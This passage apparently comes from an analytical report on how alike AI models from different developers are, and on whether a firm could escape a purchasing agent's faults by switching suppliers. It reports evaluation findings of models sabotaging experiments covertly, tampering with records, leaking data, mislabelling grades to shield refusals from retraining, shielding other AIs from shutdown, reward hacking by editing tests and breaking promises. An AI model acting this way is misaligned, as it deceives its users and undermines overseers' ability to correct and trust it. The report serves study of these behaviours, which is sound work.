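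Averaging removes most of this noise from the human answers too. The average profile of the 47 people correlated at 0.99 with the models' average profile. So the models agree with one another largely because they agree with the average participant, which is fairly reassuring.

A larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), puts models further from people. It scored 106 models and 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey on the same ten values. The models clustered in a narrow region at the edge of the human range. Most of the leading ones were closest to a group of people, about a tenth of respondents, who are unusually keen on novelty, power and independence. Eleven of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any one country did.

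The two results are compatible because correlation doesn't measure how extreme a profile is. If one profile departs from neutral by 1, 2 and 3 points on three values, and another by 2, 4 and 6, they correlate perfectly even though the second is twice as extreme. Huang and colleagues also found that models ranked the values much as people did but gave them higher scores.

The models still differ within this narrow region. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.54 away from the average person and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away, compared with an average distance of 0.53 between people. Successive releases from one developer also had different profiles. Still, the general direction matches that in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which found that models' preferences between possible outcomes became more alike as the models grew larger, and that this held across model families.

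### Shared habits

An agent's broad priorities reveal little about which carton maker it will favour. Its choices when nothing important separates the options may be a better guide. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty developers each had to give one answer where many were equally good. In one category, 95% of the answers were "oak". Models that avoided the most popular answer usually agreed on the runner-up. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that allowed a comparison.

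An agent with real quotes has more information to base its choice on than a model naming a condiment. But if two carton makers offer similar prices and quality, agents from many developers might well pick the one with the more familiar name.

Models also tend to draw the same wrong lesson from a person's past choices. Suppose the manufacturer's best human buyer always chose suppliers that admitted delays, and these suppliers also happened to write formal emails. An agent that has studied the buyer's orders must then choose between a candid supplier that writes casually and an evasive one that writes formally. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of tests with this pattern on nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. The models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, and every one did worse than chance. Telling them to look for the underlying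 value raised the figure only to 33%.

Two models from the same developer gave the same answer in 76.8% of the tests, compared with 72.2% for two models from different developers. A statistical model estimated the gap at 3.6 percentage points. Two independent models that each followed the value 30% of the time would agree in 58% of tests (0.3² + 0.7²). Measured against that baseline, similarity on the last section's 0-to-1 scale is roughly 0.45 within a developer and 0.34 across developers. Switching to another developer's model would therefore have reduced the similarity somewhat, but it would not have removed the fault, because all nine models had it.

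The nine models are now old, and the tests were deliberately extreme. In the examples, the value and the superficial feature always went together, which would rarely happen in a real buyer's orders. The tests also measure how well models infer someone else's values, not what the models themselves favour. But for a firm that delegates its purchasing, an agent that misreads what the firm wants can be as harmful as one with odd priorities of its own.

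Models from different developers also share sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites research in which models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Rates vary between model families, and one comparison found more sycophancy in Gemini than in GPT-4o. But researchers use the word for several behaviours, so comparisons between studies are unreliable. A plant manager with a favourite supplier would probably get some undeserved agreement from any developer's model, though more from some than from others.

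### Different answers to hard questions

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between models. They used AI models to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI grader scored from 0 to 6 how far each answer favoured each value.

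Most of the twelve models diverged widely on over 70,000 requests, nearly a quarter of the total. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, but that is weaker evidence of difference because disagreement in any one of the 66 possible pairs was enough.

The differences often followed developer lines. On the requests that divided the models most, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models more often expressed efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth. Other values varied between models without following developer lines. For example, some models expressed "business effectiveness" 4.5 times as often as others. Models from the same developer also disagreed. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, about 26,000 requests divided OpenAI's five models and about 21,000 divided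 Anthropic's five. The study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so its results for them may reflect the individual model rather than the developer.

All this can be true even if the models' overall profiles are nearly identical, because a profile records how often a model favours each value but not when. Suppose two purchasing agents handle the same 1,000 orders, and each puts price first in 600 of them, reliability in 300 and speed in 100. Their profiles have a correlation of 1. But if each agent's choice on a given order is unrelated to the other's, they will have the same priority on about 460 orders (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). A firm that switched from one agent to the other would see the same overall mix of priorities, but the new agent would apply a different priority to more than half of the orders.

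The studies also selected cases differently. Huang and colleagues averaged over all their dilemmas, whereas Zhang, Sleight and colleagues compared developers only on requests that had already divided the models. Neither approach is good at detecting rare misconduct, because an agent that falsifies one record in 1,000 would have almost the same profile as one that never does.

### Values depend on how researchers ask

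Another reason for caution is that the same model can appear to have different values in different tests. Huang and colleagues also gave their ten models a standard questionnaire, which describes people and asks how similar the respondent is to each. The models' questionnaire results had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. On the questionnaire, Gemini's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, while all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. In the dilemmas, Gemini was indistinguishable from the rest.

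Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, had openly available models respond to the same situations by rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between pairs of them, and writing their own answers. For the typical model, the ranking of values implied by its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the ranking implied by its choices, but at only 0.43 with the ranking implied by its written answers. Changing the order of two options affected the choices of all 18 models that gave enough usable answers to check. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also reports a weak correlation between the values a model expresses in short answers and those it expresses in long ones.

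A model's preferences also depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same comparisons while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rate at which they would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. For the manufacturer, an agent that accepts a day's delay to save $1,000 when answering a plain question might require a saving of $2,500 when drafting a report for the board.

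The values that models from different developers express can also change in the same way when the test format changes. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the values ten American and Chinese models expressed in a questionnaire with those they expressed in concrete conflicts. For each value, an average of 7.8 of the ten models shifted in the same direction, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at random. All ten gave more weight to benevolence and tradition in the conflicts. So if the manufacturer chose a new agent by questionnaire, the old and new agents' behaviour at work might differ from their answers in similar ways.

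The same researchers found that instructions could greatly change a model's expressed values. When they told a model to argue for one side of a conflict or the other, its support for the value at stake shifted as expected in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Some apparent differences between developers could therefore come from instructions, which the manufacturer can change without switching agents. A trial on past orders would be fair only if both agents had the instructions and tools they would have in actual use.

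### Giving another model the same job

The closest thing to a direct test of replacement is to put different models in the same job and count how often each misbehaves. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in 2025 with simulated companies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from every developer in the test sometimes used blackmail or leaked confidential information. That result suggested that switching developers would not help much, but the follow-up results were more mixed.

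*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) tested models from six developers in new simulated jobs, running each model 20 times in each job. In the first, the agent works at an AI company whose managers have decided to go ahead with an experiment on another model after hearing the agent's ethical objection. In the second, the founder of a failed start-up asks the agent to help close the company, and the files show a suspicious payment to the founder. The researchers counted how often the agent altered company records in a way that could hide the evidence. In the third, an AI company is about to publish a misleading safety result, and the researchers counted how often the agent sent confidential information to outsiders without permission.

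In the fourth test, models graded transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, either to help with an experiment designed to distress an AI or to support mass surveillance. The graders had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant", but the researchers told the graders that developers would use that label to train such refusals out of future models.

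The table gives the range across each developer's models. The first four results columns are out of 20 runs, and the last is a percentage of 90 gradings.

| Developer | Covert sabotage | Unauthorised but disclosed intervention | Altering records | Leaking to outsiders | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 2–13 | 0–8 | 0–3 | 62–86% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 5–7 | 13–17 | 0–1 | 11% |
| Google | 0–11 | 8 | 0–13 | 0–1 | 1% |
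| xAI | 0 | 3 | 19 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1 | 12% |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 10 | 17 | 0 | 14% |

Every model in the first job sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team it had done so. Covert sabotage was much rarer. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of its 20 runs and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so once, while the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 runs, more than any other model. That suspicion doesn't seem to explain the sabotage, because the model secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8.

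The models differed most in record tampering. DeepSeek V4 altered the records every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Versions from the same developer also differed. Among Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Pro altered the records 6 times and Gemini 3 Flash 13 times. In some runs, instead of just refusing to help the founder, a model used the founder's laptop to warn the victims, which would be a serious problem for the user if the model had misread the situation.

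In the grading test, all five Claude models usually gave the wrong label, while the four models from other developers rarely did. The stated consequence of the label clearly influenced the Claude graders. When the researchers reversed it, so that the label "compliant" would count against refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, though several of them then often declined to give a label. A firm that used one Claude model to grade another might have the same problem if it switched to a newer Claude grader, but probably less of it if it switched to a grader from another developer.

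### How far to trust the comparison

Lynch and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of models. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined them against particular models, so a low failure rate in another model may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. They developed the sabotage scenario largely with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the transcripts in the grading test involved the kind of refusal that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so graders from other developers might skew their labels just as readily to protect something they favoured.

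This problem seems less serious for record tampering. The researchers refined that scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which should, if anything, have made Opus 4.5 look worse than models that got less attention. Yet Opus 4.5 altered the records in only 2 of 20 runs.

The samples are also small. Twenty runs are enough to show that a model's behaviour recurs, but with a standard 95% interval, a model that never misbehaved in 20 runs could still do so up to 16% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's covert sabotage, the interval runs from 34% to 74%. Chance could explain a difference between 0 and 3 misbehaving runs out of 20, though not one between 0 and 20.

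*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced both problems by giving ten models from five developers the same 35 workplace scenarios, 25 times each. In these scenarios, an agent doing routine tasks comes across a threat to itself or its work, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to respond improperly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in 0.2% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62.1%. OpenAI's models misbehaved in between 4% and 19% of runs, and those from DeepSeek and xAI in about a third. No two models were vulnerable to the same threats to the same degree. When there was neither a threat nor an opportunity, no model misbehaved in more than 1.3% of runs.

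These results suggest that a firm might gain a good deal by switching to a newer model from the same developer. The rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Sonnet 4.6. A firm that changed developers carelessly could do much worse, since moving from GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have raised the rate almost fifteenfold.

A model that rarely commits one kind of misconduct may often commit another. In the start-up scenario, GPT-5.5 altered the records in 13 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 6, the reverse of their order in *AM-Bench*. This is probably because the start-up scenario tests whether an agent will help its user do something wrong, while *AM-Bench* tests whether it will do something wrong on its own. An agent that does whatever its user asks could fail the first test but pass the second.

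### What a change of developer would fix

The record-tampering results give a rough idea of ρ, the correlation of dispositions, for one kind of misconduct. If a model counts as bad when it altered the records in more than half of its runs, six of the 13 models (46%) were bad. For each bad model, an average of 41% of the models from other developers were also bad. So a firm that learned its own model was bad would have learned almost nothing about another developer's model, as one would expect if ρ were close to zero. Thirteen models are too few to estimate ρ precisely, and the cut-off at half is arbitrary, but the result is far from the near-perfect correlation between value profiles.

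With ρ near zero, replacing a model can select for better behaviour. A firm that left GPT-5.5 for a model picked at random from the other developers would, on average, have cut the rate of tampering from 65% to 40%. If it had tested the candidates first, it could have found one that never tampered in 20 runs. Replacement would probably also reduce covert sabotage and biased grading, where one model or one developer accounted for most of the misbehaviour.

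By contrast, each of the twelve models made unauthorised but disclosed interventions at least twice in 20 runs, so a firm could find a model that did so less often but not one that never did. The tendency to protect other AI agents from shutdown follows the same pattern, and sycophancy probably does too.

Switching developers would help least with the habits that models share most: their broad priorities, their preference for the obvious choice among equally good options, and their readiness to copy superficial features of a person's past decisions. The manufacturer's original complaint looks more like one of these habits than like sabotage. If its agents favour certain carton makers because the names are familiar, or because past buyers happened to use them, another developer's agents may well do the same. If the agents had also altered the purchasing records to hide the $400,000, the firm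 would have a much better chance of finding a model from another developer that would not.

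## Why do separately trained models come out alike?

Whether the manufacturer can avoid its agents' habits by changing suppliers depends partly on where the habits came from. If two developers' models picked up a habit from the same contractor, a model from a developer that never used that contractor may not have it. If the habit comes from text that every developer uses, or from a pressure that all training creates, changing suppliers is less likely to help.

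### Overlapping text

Much of a base model's training text comes from the public web, so two developers that gather pages separately will still gather many of the same ones. If those pages praise a few large carton makers, both base models will be trained on that praise.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) looked for shared preferences in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. When a prompt included a few examples or resembled a request to an assistant, the models strongly favoured the classic metaphors for time, a river and a thief. Their choices of metaphor were also very similar for doubt and language, but less so for nostalgia and hope, so each developer's choice of training text may matter too.

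Other studies attribute more of the similarity to later training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compared base models with their later versions on open-ended prompts about climate change. Later training made the answers less varied, and among the later versions, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. *The One-Word Census* followed three openly available training sequences and found that fine-tuning on examples of good answers moved models furthest towards the answers most models give.

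These findings fit together if later training exaggerates a preference that was already there. Suppose two base models each name the same well-known carton maker 30% of the time and spread the rest of their answers evenly over 14 others. They will agree in about 12% of cases. If each developer's later training raises the favourite's share to 90%, they will agree in about 81% of cases, although neither has acquired a new preference. Later training can also change which answer is the favourite. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* found that the metaphors that dominated in a base model did not always dominate afterwards.

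### Learning from a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a rival's model is more contentious, because the rival's terms of service usually forbid it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek to members of the US Congress earlier that month. Critics replied that American developers had also trained on other people's writing without permission. DeepSeek had already said in a 2025 paper in *Nature* that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into its base model's training data, but that some of the web pages it had collected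 contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

If that account is right, a developer can learn from a rival without meaning to. People post AI-written answers online, and developers collect them in their next round of training data. A buyer could avoid a developer that copies on purpose, but nearly every developer that trains on recent web pages will have absorbed some of its rivals' output.

Training a model on a rival's answers doesn't necessarily reproduce the rival's conduct. In the start-up scenario from the last section, Claude models altered the start-up's records much less often than Moonshot's and DeepSeek's models did. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did train on Claude's answers, their models did not pick up Claude's relative restraint in that scenario. A developer that wants a rival's skill at programming will mostly collect answers about programming, and those may contain few examples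 of an agent refusing to hide a suspicious payment.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation could also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises, a teacher model is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Researchers fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone, and its answers sometimes show a fondness for cats too, and may even open with "Purrfect!"

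Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, and some simple mathematics suggests why. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If the student starts from the same base weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. In the simplest case, training the student to close that gap moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

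Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and usually moves a little way along it, even if the prompts ask only for numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* casts doubt on how general subliminal learning is. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. If the title is right and the effect depends on LoRA, a developer that trains all of a model's weights has less to worry about.

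Hidden traits are therefore probably a minor risk when one developer distills another's model and the two use separate base models. Visible traits are a larger risk because they can spread without a shared base. A student model trained on thousands of recommendations for the same carton maker can learn to recommend it, whatever its starting weights. Hidden traits matter more when two vendors build on the same openly available base model and one trains on the other's outputs. In that case, removing every mention of carton makers from the data might not remove the preference.

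### The same contractors and the same methods

Developers also buy parts of their training from the same companies. To teach a model which answers people prefer, a developer pays people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict their choices, and uses that model's predictions as the score in reinforcement learning. Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit people for such work, have each served several leading developers. Contractors also sell automatically scored practice tasks, such as a simulated office where an agent has to place orders. If a contractor instructs its raters to mark down any answer that recommends an obscure supplier, every customer's model could learn to avoid recommending such suppliers.

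The mechanism is plausible, but developers rarely disclose who supplied which data, so outsiders have little chance to test it. The Decoder reports that researchers measured 82% overlap between the answers of DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They could only speculate about the cause, suggesting shared data pipelines, AI-generated text in the training data, and similar ways of training models to behave well.

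Methods spread more openly. GRPO, now a common form of reinforcement learning, comes from a paper that DeepSeek published in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Two developers that use GRPO with similar scoring will push their models in similar directions, even though nothing in the method concerns carton makers.

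*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports identical tests on models released over four years. Whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on its developer. This is one sign that developers change in step, because the same pattern would appear if they adopted similar methods at about the same time and applied them in their own ways. A general rise in ability would also produce it.

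### When training rewards the same fault

Two developers that shared no text, contractors or methods could still produce the same fault if their training rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very small artificial system trained by GRPO. The reward depended only on each action's hidden quality. Some actions also had a trait that played no part in the reward. The trait spread when it was more common among the good actions and declined when it was less common among them.

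The Price equation describes this pattern in evolutionary biology, where a trait becomes more common in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If large carton makers happen to fill more of the practice orders correctly, a preference for them can spread during training even if no score measures size.

How fast it spreads depends on where it starts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the behaviour of a fine-tuned model helped to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that the frequency of a given behaviour could change dramatically. Under GRPO, a habit that appears in a fraction π of attempts, with an average score of Ā relative to the group, gains weight in each batch of training by

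κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Suppose attempts with the habit score g standard deviations better than attempts without it. Relative to the group, the average is then (1 − π)g with the habit and −πg without it. The logarithm of the habit's odds therefore rises by 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch. This is slow when the habit is rare. With the same advantage g, a habit that starts in 1% of attempts needs about 17 times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts in 20%.

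Overlapping training text can therefore give different developers' models similar habits before reinforcement learning starts. If reinforcement learning then rewards those habits, it can strengthen them more easily because they are already present.

### Learning to please the grader

Almost any training programme could reward a model for passing the grader's checks without doing the task properly. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's attempts, and it can only score what it checks. Suppose a practice task gives full marks for a cheap order and a report that says the agent compared five quotes. An agent that compared two and wrote "five" scores as well as one that compared all five, and finishes sooner. The details differ from task to task, but working out what the grader checks helps in all of them.

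*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told them apart by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite. They then compared it with another copy fine-tuned on documents with those preferences swapped.

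They applied this to four stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, with no safety training. Most of the tests used harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This makes it less likely that later stages had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

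In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. A second test, on falsifying reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

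All this comes from a single training run, and on two of the four main sets of tasks the increase was small or uncertain. For the question of similarity between developers, another of the paper's experiments is more useful. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models from different developers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks scored by automatic tests. Both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one feature of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's model and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot's. So the same pressure moved both models in the same direction, but by very different amounts. (The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean less to Moonshot's model.)

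Signs of the tendency have also appeared in developers' ordinary training and testing. Højmark and colleagues cite early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their answers to match. They also cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the model hid code in its early submissions to extract information about the tests it had to pass.

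The manufacturer would have a problem if its candidates were all reward-seeking. The grader that such agents try to satisfy can be a monitor in actual use as well as a score in training. A reward-seeking purchasing agent would buy well wherever it expected an audit, including during a trial on past orders, so every candidate might pass and then overpay on orders that nobody checked.

### Does more varied training help?

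When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually vary its training until that lesson no longer leads to high scores. For example, an agent that has learned to pick the first supplier on the list will score worse once the lists come in random order. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will score well on the new tasks too.

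More varied training may even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

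Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice attempts. If the developer divides them evenly among 10 kinds of task, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the skills specific to each kind, compared with only 10 if there are 1,000 kinds. In both cases, the model can practice a strategy that works on every kind of task in all 10,000 attempts, so more variety gives general strategies an advantage over task-specific skills.

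The blog post *Physics of RL* used a toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. A commenter on the post stated the condition more exactly, saying that reward-seeking has to carry over between tasks better than the model can learn the skills each task requires. Another commenter noted that arithmetic also carries over well, and there is nothing wrong with that. Varied training should also favour comparing quotes carefully, and which general strategy becomes dominant will depend on how often careful work and pleasing the grader lead to different scores.

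Developers can influence how strongly their models tend to please graders. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, and the resulting models did better on most tests of alignment. The tendency to please graders may therefore exist in every developer's models but be stronger in some than in others.

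### Are models growing more alike?

If these causes are getting stronger, the manufacturer's alternatives may be getting worse each year. For *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set of prompts asked for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer, and the other contained 100 open-ended requests from real users. They turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between answers from different providers' models in the same period. A distance of 0 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

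For the unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For the real requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that the result was not due to a provider with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance fell in every repetition for both sets of prompts.

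The trend is less clear by other measures. *The One-Word Census* found no overall trend across the main developers' releases after allowing for each model's place in its product range. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models moved towards the common answers, while Claude's fifth generation moved away. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports three measures on which models grew less alike between 2024 and 2026, even as each became more repetitive. The models' answers shared much of their content but opened and closed in distinctive ways. Perhaps different developers' models increasingly give the same ideas but present them differently.

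None of these studies measured misconduct. Two models can both suggest using a shoe as a plant pot, yet only one of them may falsify a purchasing record. Parikh tested both kinds of behaviour and found that models alike in one could differ in the other. Asked to pick a word, 27 of 44 models answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries. But when an instruction contradicted a project's documentation, some coding agents always followed it without mentioning the conflict, and others never did. A single model's result could also change with the software around it.

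Patel and colleagues could not tell whether distillation, shared data or common training techniques caused the convergence they found. The cause matters to a buyer because some of these depend much more than others on the choice of supplier.

### What a buyer could avoid

| Cause of similarity | Could the buyer avoid it by choosing a different supplier? |
|---|---|
| Deliberate distillation from a rival | Yes, if the buyer can find out who trained on whose outputs |
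| Shared contractors | Yes in principle, though developers seldom name them |
| A shared base model | Yes, by choosing a product with a different base |
| Published training methods | Partly, because developers apply them differently |
| Overlapping web text, including AI-written pages | Hardly, among general-purpose models |
| Rewards for pleasing the grader | Probably not entirely, but the strength varies |

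The manufacturer could ask each vendor which base model its agent uses, whether another company's model supplied any of the training data, and who provided the human feedback and practice tasks. If two vendors give the same answers, switching from one to the other is a poor way to escape a fault they share. Different answers are encouraging but weaker evidence, since both vendors' models will still have been trained on much of the same web text.

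If the agents favour certain carton makers because web text praises them, a new supplier's agent will probably start with the same preference, and the manufacturer would do better to give its current agent reliable data on prices and deliveries than to replace it. If the preference came from training on one contractor's practice orders, an agent from a supplier that never bought those orders could be worth the $150,000 switching cost. The manufacturer can get some evidence of the cause by giving the same quotes to a few openly available base models. If they already favour the same makers, the cause is probably the web text.

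## How many independent suppliers of AI agents are there?

The manufacturer will find far more alternatives by counting products than by counting the models underneath them. Harvard D3, a research institute, reports roughly 1,600 active firms selling AI applications, and says the layers below are much more concentrated. OpenRouter, a marketplace for software developers, offers hundreds of models from many companies. Far fewer companies train their own base models. *The One-Word Census* tested models from more than twenty developers, some of which may have started from another company's base model.

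AI agents that look like separate options can come from one supplier, as Anthropic's Claude models show. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same underlying model but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable 5 directly, including in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it through their clouds. Anthropic's assistant for Slack, the workplace chat service, ran on an older model, Opus 4.8, in June, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026).

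Suppose the manufacturer's shortlist has six entries: Fable 5 sold by Anthropic, Fable 5 sold by Amazon, Fable 5 sold by Google, Claude Cowork running Fable 5, the Slack assistant running Opus 4.8, and an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These six products come from four sellers but use only three models, made by two developers. If Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were built on the same base model, the list has only two base models.

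The number of developers a buyer can choose from depends on what the buyer needs. For the hardest work there may be only three or four, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A firm that uses an agent to buy cartons can probably use a cheaper model, so it could also choose from several Chinese developers and some smaller American and European ones.

### Who gets the money

Published market shares measure different things, and OpenAI leads in some of them while Anthropic leads in others.

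*2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, which lets a company's own software call a model. OpenAI receives 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, 44.8% of the payments company Ramp's American business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

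Among consumers, OpenAI is ahead. The table sets these measures side by side.

| What the figure measures | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business API spending | 2026 | 55% | 31% |
| Share of Ramp's US business customers paying the company | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| Share of US consumers paying the company | April 2026 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| Share of UK spending on personal subscriptions | July 2026 | 29% | 53% |
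| Share of AI chatbot users worldwide | End of May 2026 | – | 46.4% |

The American consumer figures come from *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), and the British ones from the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. The worldwide figure is an estimate by the data firm Sensor Tower, reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*.

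Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure spending or count paying businesses. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers, so a share of spending mostly reflects the preferences of a few heavy users, many of them technology companies. In a count of paying businesses, a firm that spends $20 a month counts as much as one that spends $2 million. Ramp's percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI also overlap. Only 56.8% of its businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both companies.

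Survey results also differ because people report what they use whether or not they pay for it. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, with Ramp's payment records, which showed 55.9% adoption in September. McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries, and over a third worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

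The shares also change quickly. In the UK, Claude's share of personal subscription spending rose from 7% to 29% in seven months, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%. The two business measures are the most relevant for a manufacturer choosing a purchasing agent, and the same two companies are well ahead of everyone else on both.

### What a concentration index leaves out

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10², or 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classed markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

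Menlo's shares for 2026 give

55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067

The remaining 5% of spending could add at most 25 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which here is about 2.5. Menlo's shares for the year before were 40%, 27% and 21%, which give an index of at least 2,770, or about three and a half equal-sized suppliers. By this measure, business API spending became more concentrated in a single year, largely because Google's share fell by more than half.

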